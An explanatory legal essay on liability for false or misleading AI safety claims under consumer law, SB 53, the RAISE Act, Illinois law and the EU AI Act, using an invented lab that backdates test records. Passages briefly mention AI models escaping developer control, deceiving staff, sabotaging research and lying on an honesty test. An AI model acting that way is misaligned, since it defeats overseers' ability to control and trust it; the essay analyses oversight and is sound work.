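# Legal liability for false statements about AI safety practices

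## What counts as a false statement about AI safety?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish a good deal about how they keep those models from doing serious harm, including the tests they run, the outside experts they bring in and the conditions under which they would hold a model back. Governments, customers and investors have few other ways of knowing what happens inside these companies, so they depend on these statements being true.

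American law has separate rules to protect consumers from deceptive selling, investors from fraud and officials from false reports, but no general ban on lying. Two states have added statutes specifically for developers of advanced AI: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Whether a company is liable for a false safety statement therefore depends on where and to whom it made the statement, what exactly it said, and what it knew.

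### Where companies talk about safety

The broadest document is the safety framework, in which a company explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic adopted its first in September 2023. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026 and provides for risk reports and outside review. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. They differ over how to define levels of risk, how often to test, and whether a company might respond to a dangerous model by deleting it or only by pausing its development.

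Regulators and outside researchers use these frameworks to judge what a company then does, but the frameworks are often vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria and found many points missing or under-specified. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would score 54%, three times the median. This matters legally because the less a company commits to, the harder it is to show that it lied about keeping its commitments.

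A system card accompanies a particular model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) gives two reasons for publishing such results: they give the public evidence for safety claims, and they let outsiders scrutinize the methods. The most specific claims tend to appear in system cards. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, evaluated pre-release versions of the model, and it includes the scores. SecureBio could contradict that claim if it were untrue. The group also publishes its own findings, including unfavorable ones. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on an earlier OpenAI model, says that the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best performers refuse more than 90%.

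Companies use looser language on websites and in interviews, which address customers and the general public. Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced a model "that we've made safe for general use". No test could settle whether that phrase is true, because it doesn't specify what the model is safe against or to what degree. But the same announcement includes a figure that can be checked, that the model's safeguards trigger on average in less than 5% of sessions.

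Companies also make statements about AI safety in documents for investors. When Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, it referred to its commitment to AI "safety and responsibility" on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the same filing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A notice on the cover states that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, has not passed judgment on the filing's accuracy.

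Some statements go only to officials. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. Officials may have no other information to check these summaries against.

Public claims about AI safety rest on internal test records, which outsiders rarely read. The important entry is often a date. For example, SecureBio noted that it had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Such an entry shows whether a test came before or after a release, so a person covering up a missed test would want to change it.

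### An invented example: Lab A

Suppose that Lab A, a fictional large AI developer, writes in the system card for a new model, "Before release, outside experts completed tests of whether the model would help with biological weapons." The experts had begun these tests, but Lab A cut them short to release the model sooner. An employee then backdated the test record so that the tests appear to have been finished before the release. The earlier release earned Lab A $60 million. As far as anyone knows, the model has not hurt anyone.

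The sentence in the card is false, because the experts did not complete the tests. Now change a few words: "Outside experts tested the model for help with biological weapons before release." Every word of that is true. Most readers will still assume that the testing ran its course, and Lab A has kept back the one fact that would correct them. The sentence is misleading. Loosen it again, to "We work with leading outside experts to keep our models safe", and hardly anything is left that evidence could disprove. The facts have not changed, nor has the $60 million, but the claim has gone from false to misleading to merely vague, and a lawyer who wanted to sue over it would have less to work with at each step. (The backdated record is just as false in all three versions.)

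An honest version was also possible. In the Astra card, OpenAI reported about a different set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute "was not able to complete" its tests of how well monitors can oversee the model when it acts as an agent, and that limited time had reduced the depth of the institute's analysis.

### False, misleading or silent

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, defines a misrepresentation in its policy statement on deception as "an express or implied statement contrary to fact" (FTC, 1983). A misleading omission occurs when a seller leaves out qualifying information needed to keep a claim from misleading. Lab A's original sentence fits the definition of a misrepresentation, and the softened one fits the definition of a misleading omission, or half-truth.

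Disclosing the truth in an appendix may not be enough, because the FTC judges the overall impression. It warns that accurate text may not cure a false headline and that fine print may not correct a misleading claim. It also judges a claim addressed to specialists in light of what specialists know. Biosecurity researchers who read a system card line by line might notice that Lab A had written "tested" where others write "completed", but a customer who reads the launch announcement would not.

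In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* that private investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the main federal rule against misleading statements to investors, but can still sue over half-truths. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Sonia Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Saying nothing about it is a pure omission, while telling his parents that he had dessert is a half-truth.

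AI companies sometimes say nothing about a model's safety. According to *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 without a system card, although it published one for the sibling model GPT-5.4 Thinking. If so, there was no Pro card that could be false. A critic would have to argue that readers mistakenly took the Thinking card to cover both models, and point to wording in it that encouraged the mistake. Otherwise, silence is unlawful only where a rule requires the company to disclose information. The frontier AI statutes include some rules of this kind.

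### Fact, opinion, promise and puffery

Lab A's sentence about completed tests is a statement of fact because evidence available when Lab A published it could show whether it was true. Much of what companies publish about safety is harder to verify. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. That judgment is an opinion, and a later discovery that the model was more dangerous would not by itself make it a lie.

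An opinion can still be deceptive. The FTC treats an opinion as actionable if the speaker does not honestly hold it, if it misrepresents the speaker's qualifications or the basis for the opinion, or if the listener reasonably hears an implied statement of fact. Suppose Lab A had written, "Based on completed outside testing, we judge the risk to be low." Even if its managers sincerely believed the risk was low, they would have misrepresented the basis for their opinion by saying the testing was complete.

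Safety frameworks contain many promises, which raise another difficulty. "Outside experts will complete tests before every release" is a statement about the future. If Lab A meant it at the time and later changed course, the broken promise is not automatically a false statement, but if Lab A never intended to keep it, the promise was deceptive from the start. "We followed our framework for this release" is a claim about the past. Checking it requires the version of the framework that applied at the time, since some companies revise theirs often.

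Puffery is praise or aspiration too vague for a court to treat as fact. The FTC generally does not pursue exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. But when the seller of a television antenna argued that "electronic miracle" was puffery, the commission disagreed, because the phrase made the seller's other grossly exaggerated claims more believable. A "commitment" to safety and responsibility looks like puffery on almost any view. "Safe for general use" is less clearly puffery, because customers do take assurances of safety seriously and this one introduced a description of particular safeguards.

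### Whether it mattered, and who knew

A false statement creates liability under most of these laws only if it is material, which means important enough to affect the decision of the person the law protects. The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express or significantly involves health or safety. Lab A's sentence meets both conditions, so the FTC would presume that it is material. Lab A could respond that people who use a chatbot to draft e-mails may not choose it for its biological weapons testing, and that the danger from skipped tests falls mostly on strangers who never bought anything. An investor's decision depends instead on whether the truth about the tests would have changed what the company seemed to be worth.

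In its statement, the FTC says it looks closely before bringing a deception case over cheap goods that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, because a seller who wants repeat customers has little reason to lie about them. That reasoning doesn't apply to safety testing, because nobody can tell from using Lab A's model whether the experts finished their work.

Laws differ widely on what the speaker must have known. Some errors are innocent. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of tests, to correct for a misconfiguration. The FTC's definition of deception does not require intent to deceive, so an honest mistake can qualify if it is material and likely to mislead. California's SB 53 excuses a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. Securities fraud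 requires scienter, which means an intent to deceive or, in most courts, a high degree of recklessness. Federal crimes of lying to the government generally require the person to have known the statement was false.

For Lab A, this raises the difficult question of whose knowledge counts. If the managers who cut the tests short also approved the system card, the answer is easy. But the card's writers may have looked up the backdated record and believed it. The company would then have published a false statement that its writers thought was true, while another employee knew the truth. Courts disagree on when an employee's knowledge counts as the company's.

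### Who may sue, and for what

The remedy depends on who brings the case. A civil penalty is money that a company pays to the state for breaking a law, and nobody has to prove a loss. Under SB 53, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Damages compensate people who can show that the falsehood caused them a loss. Lab A's customers would struggle to show this because the model worked and hurt nobody. Shareholders would have a better chance if they bought shares at a high price and the price fell when the truth came out.

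Disgorgement is a court order to give up the profits of unlawful conduct. The $60 million matters most for this remedy, although the plaintiff would have to connect the money to the false statement and not just to the sale of a good product.

An injunction orders a company to stop doing something or to fix it, for instance by correcting the system card. The FTC can ask a federal court for one, and it need not prove actual injury to consumers in a deception case, according to a 2019 outline from NYIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers in New York. States can combine remedies. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI relies on both the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law; "abatement" means an order to remove the nuisance. Criminal fines require a prosecutor and a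 conviction, and an individual such as the employee who backdated Lab A's record could also face prison.

Four bodies of law might apply to Lab A:

| Body of law | Audience it protects | State of mind required | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier AI statutes (SB 53, RAISE Act) | The public and state officials | Under SB 53, no proof of intent, but an exception for reasonable statements in good faith | State attorneys general |
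| Consumer protection law | Consumers | Usually none; a material claim likely to mislead is enough | The FTC and state attorneys general; under some state laws, consumers |
| Law on false records and false reports to government | Government agencies and investigators | Generally knowledge, and for some crimes an intent to obstruct | Mainly prosecutors |
| Securities law | Investors | Scienter for fraud; less for some errors in share offering documents | The SEC, investors and, for crimes, federal prosecutors |

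## What do the laws on frontier AI forbid companies to misstate?

California, New York and, since July 2026, Illinois each have a law for developers of the most powerful AI models. All three forbid these companies to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuse statements that were both honest and reasonable. Lab A's claim that outside experts completed its biological weapons tests very probably breaks such a ban. But the penalties are small. On most readings, California could collect between $1 million and a few million dollars. The European Union can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, but its rules mainly concern what companies tell regulators.

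### The two bans in California's SB 53

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, contains two bans. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk its models pose or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer, whose annual revenue including its affiliates' exceeds $500 million, also may not make such a statement about whether it has carried out or complied with its safety framework.

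Both bans apply wherever the company makes the statement. A system card counts, and so would an interview, a social media post or one of the confidential summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services.

SB 53's ban is limited to false statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The ban doesn't cover a false claim that a chatbot protects children's privacy, even if many parents rely on it.

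Lab A's lawyers might argue that if the model could never have helped anyone build a weapon, the sentence was not about a "foreseeable" risk. That reading would defeat the purpose of the law, because a company learns whether the risk exists by running the tests. SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess "the potential for catastrophic risks". A court would more likely treat testing for biological weapons as part of managing catastrophic risk, whatever the tests would have found.

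SB 53 does not define "materially". In the law's opening findings, the legislature wrote that the government and the public need "timely and accurate information" from developers. This suggests that a false statement is material if the truth would have mattered to an official or a citizen trying to judge how dangerous the model was. Lab A would do worse under that test than under one based on customers, because it could no longer argue that biosecurity doesn't matter to people who use a chatbot to draft e-mails.

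### The exception for honest and reasonable statements

The bans do not cover a statement that was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". A company that sincerely believed a false claim but had no sensible basis for it is still liable, so the state can win without proving an intent to deceive. Suppose a lab publishes the wrong scores from a weapons test because an engineer misconfigured the test, the kind of error that OpenAI corrected in its HealthBench results. The lab would have a good defense if it had checked the scores with ordinary care, but a poor one if its own staff had warned that they looked wrong.

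Lab A has no defense if the managers who cut the tests short also approved the system card. If the card's writers trusted the backdated record, Lab A could argue that they wrote in good faith and that checking the record was reasonable. The attorney general would reply that the law binds the developer as a whole, including the employee who changed the date. SB 53 has no rule on whose knowledge counts or which side must prove good faith. In any case, once Lab A's managers learned the truth, they could not repeat the claim in good faith, although it is less clear whether leaving the old card online would count as repeating it.

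### Why softer wording helps Lab A less here

SB 53 covers misleading statements as well as false ones, so Lab A would face the same legal risk if it told the half-truth that outside experts "tested" the model.

SB 53 limits how vague a large developer can be. By the time it releases a new frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card can serve as this report. Lab A therefore had to describe what the outside experts did, and a card with only the vaguest version of its claim, "We work with leading outside experts to keep our models safe", would probably not meet the requirement. Failing to publish a compliant report carries the same maximum penalty as making a false statement.

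A company can also violate the reporting duty by saying nothing. The LessWrong post reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without a system card. If that is correct, whether OpenAI violated the duty would depend on whether Pro was a new or "substantially modified" model and, if so, whether OpenAI had published the required information elsewhere.

The laws leave an honest company a good deal of freedom. Gluck points out in the chart *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any specific test. Under the false-statement bans alone, Lab A could have skipped the outside experts and said so. It could also have redacted details to protect trade secrets or public safety, as long as it described what kind of information it had removed and why, and kept the full version for five years.

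### Who pays

SB 53 bans all frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but it penalizes only the large ones. The penalty clause covers "a large frontier developer," and no other clause penalizes smaller companies. This gap could matter because a start-up can raise and spend billions of dollars on training before it earns $500 million a year. If Lab A were such a start-up, its statement would be unlawful, but SB 53 would not penalize it. The state would need another law, and it could try California's unfair competition law, which lets the attorney general sue over business practices that violate other statutes. SB 53 leaves such remedies in place.

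Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that SB 53 lacks the express bar on private lawsuits in the New York and Illinois laws. At most, this omission leaves customers and competitors more room to rely on a violation of SB 53 when they sue under another law. It does not give them a right to sue under SB 53 itself.

The penalty clause also does not provide for an injunction or disgorgement. If Lab A paid the maximum penalty for a single violation, it would keep $59 million of the $60 million it earned by releasing early.

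### What counts as one violation

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million "per violation", with the amount depending on how severe the violation was. It has no rule for counting violations, so the maximum total penalty is uncertain.

Lab A made one false claim in one document. If it repeated the claim in a launch announcement and an interview, the attorney general could count three violations. Even without repetition, the state might count three, one for each duty Lab A breached. The claim violates the ban on false statements and arguably makes the transparency report non-compliant. Stopping the tests early may also have departed from Lab A's own framework, and SB 53 penalizes such departures separately. Lab A would argue that all of this was a single act of misconduct.

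Counting violations by the number of readers would give much larger totals. California's supreme court did something similar in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill Corp.)* (1973), a case about encyclopedia sales, when it counted violations of the state's false advertising law by the number of people to whom the sellers had made the false claims. But the maximum penalty in that case was $2,500 per violation. At $1 million per violation, a system card with 10,000 readers would expose Lab A to $10 billion in penalties, and legislators who had just lowered the maximum are unlikely to have intended that.

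Counting by the day also seems unlikely, because legislators who want a daily penalty usually specify one, as New York did for companies that file false ownership information.

### How legislators narrowed SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his broader bill on the same models, SB 1047, in 2024. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to carry out their recommendations.

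Legislators also scaled back the new bill to answer opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing on 11 September 2025. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. They raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, so fewer companies could owe a penalty. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

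A reasonable case can be made for the good-faith exception. Without it, a lab would risk a penalty for every material error, however careful it had been, and would be safest publishing as little as the law allowed. The lower maximum penalty is harder to defend this way, because it benefits a company that lied on purpose as much as one that made a careless mistake. Whether $1 million can still deter companies depends partly on their chance of getting caught, which a later section discusses.

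Legislators also removed developers' risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements. Developers send only confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, and these summaries are exempt from the public records law. If Lab A repeated its false claim in one of them, it would still break the law, but the outside experts who knew the claim was false would probably never see it.

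### New York's amended RAISE Act

New York passed a harsher law, then brought it close to California's before it took effect. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, explains that the amendment reduced these limits to $1 million and $3 million and replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with the $500 million revenue test. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

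The false-statement bans in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the exception to them match California's almost word for word. The attorney general need not prove intent, and Lab A's claim would be as unlawful as it is in California. As in California, only large developers face penalties for false statements. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, but a model used across the country will easily meet that condition.

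A difference in wording could make false claims easier to prove under New York's law than under California's. California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" matters such as outside testing, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The more detail a framework contains, the easier it is to check a developer's later claim to have followed it. Gluck thinks the change of verb may make no practical difference, though it might modestly signal that regulators expect an account of actual operations.

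New York's law sets a higher maximum penalty for "subsequent" violations but does not define the term. Suppose Lab A makes its false claim in a system card, a launch announcement and an interview, and a court treats these as three violations. If the second and third count as subsequent because they came later, the maximum total penalty is $7 million. If a violation is subsequent only when a court has already penalized an earlier one, the maximum total is $3 million.

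A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will administer the law. It will receive reports of serious safety incidents and regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, and it must consider passing these on to the attorney general. It can also make rules, including new reporting requirements. For example, it could consider requiring developers to report the start and end dates of outside tests. Under that rule, Lab A would have had to either admit the problem or tell a more specific lie.

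The office cannot impose the $1 million or $3 million penalties, which the attorney general must seek in court. It can fine companies only for falsehoods in a separate registration statement, in which each large developer lists its owners, addresses and contacts. After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to correct false information in that statement. Neither this power nor the attorney general's extends to making a company correct a misleading system card. Gluck's chart lists injunctions among the attorney general's remedies, but the amended penalty section provides only for civil penalties.

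### Illinois joins in 2027

Governor J. B. Pritzker signed a third law of this kind on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the two bans, the exception, and New York's ceilings of $1 million and then $3 million. The ceilings again apply only to large developers and only in a suit by the attorney general.

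*Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, a client alert from the law firm Shumaker, gives 1 January 2027 as the start of Illinois's ban on false statements. The state does not require companies to have a safety framework until 2028, so during 2027 it can penalize a company for lying about a framework that only other states require it to have.

From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will have access to unredacted documents and must report whether the company substantially complied with the section of the law that contains the false-statement bans. Lab A's auditor would therefore have a reason to compare the sentence in the system card with the test records. Neither California nor New York requires this kind of audit.

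From January 2027, a company could violate all three laws with a single false sentence, because each law leaves the remedies under other laws intact. If Lab A published its card in December 2026, only California could penalize the company at first, but repeating the claim in January would expose it to penalties in New York and Illinois as well. For one first violation in each state, the penalties could total at most $3 million, or 5% of what Lab A earned from the early release.

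### The European Union's larger fines

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models in Europe, including American ones. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider for an intentional or negligent infringement. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, so the fine for a single false statement might be far below the maximum.

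The duties on these providers began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Act as adopted in 2024 let the Commission fine them from 2 August 2026, and gave providers of models on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

The provisions on these models contain no general ban on false public statements about risk. The closest provision lets the Commission fine a provider that "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The phrase appears in a clause on the Commission's formal requests for documents and information, and most naturally refers to responses to those requests. It would probably not cover Lab A's system card, which was a statement to the public. But if the Commission asked for the test records and Lab A sent the backdated one, the company could face a fine. Lab A might argue that the staff who answered the request did not know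 the date was false, but because negligence is enough, it would still have to explain why nobody had checked.

The Commission could also examine the testing itself, not just what the company said about it. The Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. A company that cut tests short could breach the testing requirement even if it disclosed this publicly.

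| Law | Misstatements it penalizes | Fault required | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Material ones about catastrophic risk or the company's framework | None, but an exception for reasonable statements in good faith | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same | $1 million, then $3 million per subsequent violation | Attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
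| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | The same | The same | $1 million, then $3 million per subsequent violation | Attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied to the Commission | Intent or negligence | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | 2 August 2026 |

(The maximum penalties in the three American rows apply only to large frontier developers.)

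### Could the federal government override the state laws?

Congress can preempt state laws, meaning replace or block them with federal law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where that happens. Congress had not done so by late November 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts over the previous year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed FTC policy statement, none of which is a statute.

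The executive order, signed in December 2025, told the U.S. attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC sought comments on a statement that federal law impliedly preempts a law like Colorado's AI Act to the extent that they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued over Colorado's act, which might have provided a test case, but the state rewrote the act in May before any court ruled.

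The FTC's theory would be hard to apply to the false-statement bans because it depends on a conflict between state and federal law. Federal consumer protection law already forbids deception, so a company can obey both the state bans and federal law by telling the truth.

A federal statute would be a more serious threat to state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which was referred to two House committees that day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block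 unsafe models* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, July 2026) ties this limit to catastrophic risk from frontier AI, and Broadband Breakfast lists the areas affected as risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A ban on lying about catastrophic risk arguably falls under risk transparency. California could reply that SB 53 is not "new" because it was already in force. New York and Illinois would find that argument harder to make if Congress acted before their laws took effect. The bill would also preserve laws that apply to businesses generally, so Lab A could still be sued under ordinary consumer protection law even if the bill displaced all three state bans.

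The politics have since moved in the states' favor. In a new explanation of the bill, published on 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, when unpassed bills from the current Congress lapse and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. The New York and Illinois laws will therefore probably take effect on 1 January as planned.

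## Is it illegal for a company to depart from its published safety plan?

Departing from a published safety plan is usually legal under general American law. A company that made a promise sincerely may change its mind, but it is liable if it never meant to keep the promise, or if it goes on claiming to keep a promise it has dropped. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also penalized large frontier developers for failing to comply with their own safety frameworks, even if they never lied. But the developers write these frameworks and can rewrite them at any time, so they can avoid most of the risk by drafting carefully.

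### Lying about a plan and changing it

Suppose Lab A states in its framework, "Outside experts will complete tests for biological weapons risk before every release." Lab A then releases a model before these tests are complete.

A company's managers might promise safety tests to reassure regulators, never meaning to keep the promise, while their own schedule leaves no time for the tests. Lawyers call this promissory fraud. A promise implies that the speaker intends to keep it, so an insincere promise misstates the speaker's intention, which is a present fact. In the English case *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), a company's directors borrowed money from the public, saying they would use it to expand the business, when they really wanted it to pay pressing debts. Lord Justice Bowen held them liable because the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". California's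 Civil Code likewise counts a promise made "without any intention of performing it" as deceit.

This is hard to prove because a broken promise is not enough to show that the speaker never meant to keep it, as the California Supreme Court said in *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985). A plaintiff needs evidence of what Lab A intended when it published the framework, such as a release plan with no time set aside for the tests. The plaintiff must also have relied on the promise and lost something as a result, and few people make major decisions based on an AI company's testing policy. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), which met that condition, the court let Andrew Lazar sue a company that he said had persuaded him to move from New York to Los Angeles with assurances of job security while it was planning a reorganization that would eliminate his job.

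Now suppose that Lab A meant what it wrote and hired the experts, but dropped the tests when a competitor released a similar model. This is not promissory fraud, because Lab A described its intentions truthfully at the time. It is probably not a breach of contract either, since the public gave Lab A nothing in exchange for the promise. (A business customer whose contract incorporated the framework would have a better claim.)

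Lab A would lose this protection if it dropped the tests and still told people, "We follow our framework." That would be an ordinary false statement about the present, and an honest change of mind would not excuse it. If Lab A said nothing but left the old framework on its website, a critic could argue that readers would naturally assume it still applied.

### The duty to follow the framework

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) lists failure to comply with the framework among the violations that carry a civil penalty. If Lab A departs from its framework because it honestly changed its mind, it could therefore face a penalty of up to $1 million, even though it would probably not be liable under general law.

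The state does not have to prove that anyone was deceived. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so it doesn't excuse a departure from the plan. If Lab A's staff skipped a required test because of a scheduling error, Lab A would still have broken the law.

A developer can avoid departing from its framework by amending it. If the change is material, SB 53 requires the developer to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 does not define a "material modification". Changing "will complete tests" to "may seek tests" would surely qualify, while correcting the name of a test would not. SB 53 does not require a regulator to approve the change, and it sets no standard for how good the justification must be.

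The order of events matters, however. If Lab A releases the model in March and amends the framework in April, it has still violated the version that applied in March. But it could adopt the change on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the new framework on 31 March, in which case the public would still be reading the old promise on the day of the release. Lab A would need to be able to prove that it had adopted the change on 1 March, and until it published the new framework, it could not tell reporters that it was following its published framework.

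The justification must also be truthful. If Lab A wrote that scientific advances had made outside tests unnecessary, but its managers' e-mails showed they only wanted to release the model sooner, the justification would itself be a false statement about how Lab A manages catastrophic risk.

### How much depends on the wording

Lab A's promise is unusually firm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main account of how it handles severe risks, provides for outside evaluation of a model's capabilities only if OpenAI judges that a release "warrants deeper testing", and only "when available and feasible". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer document written to meet legal requirements, says the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts".

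Under the newer wording, Lab A could have cut its tests short, or never started them, without departing from its framework. The older wording is slightly more enforceable because it requires someone to at least consider whether the release warrants outside testing. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the older document demands and which it only encourages or allows, and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

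That may go slightly too far legally. OpenAI also writes in the framework that it does not release a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient, so a court would be slow to second-guess their judgment. But if nobody had assessed the risks, the state would have a good case.

Even a promise to halt development can leave the company in control of when it resumes. For a model with "Critical" cyber capabilities, the next level up, OpenAI promises in the framework to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model at this level. OpenAI can end a halt itself by specifying the safeguards, so it would clearly break the promise only if it continued development without doing so.

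A numerical limit is much harder for a company to evade than a vague commitment. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI responded that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but if it had been, xAI would have needed to point to that exception in the text of its framework.

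Google's framework falls somewhere in between. Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When asked about new risk evaluations, Google said the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later added that it had done further safety evaluations before the launch. If it did, it may well have kept its commitment. Gallagher's complaint is partly that outsiders could not check whether it had.

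### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-known test of the duty to comply began on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says this was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, because OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

For "large-scale internal deployment" of models at this level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment that meet the company's "High standard". A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. Internal deployment means use within OpenAI, so the clause does not concern the public release itself.

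The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Gallagher writes for, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by not putting these safeguards in place. The allegation has some support in the system card, where OpenAI wrote that it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and that this did not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which OpenAI assesses whether its safeguards are good enough.

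OpenAI denied the allegation and said it was "confident in our compliance", according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant that the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said its tests and its experts' judgment showed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

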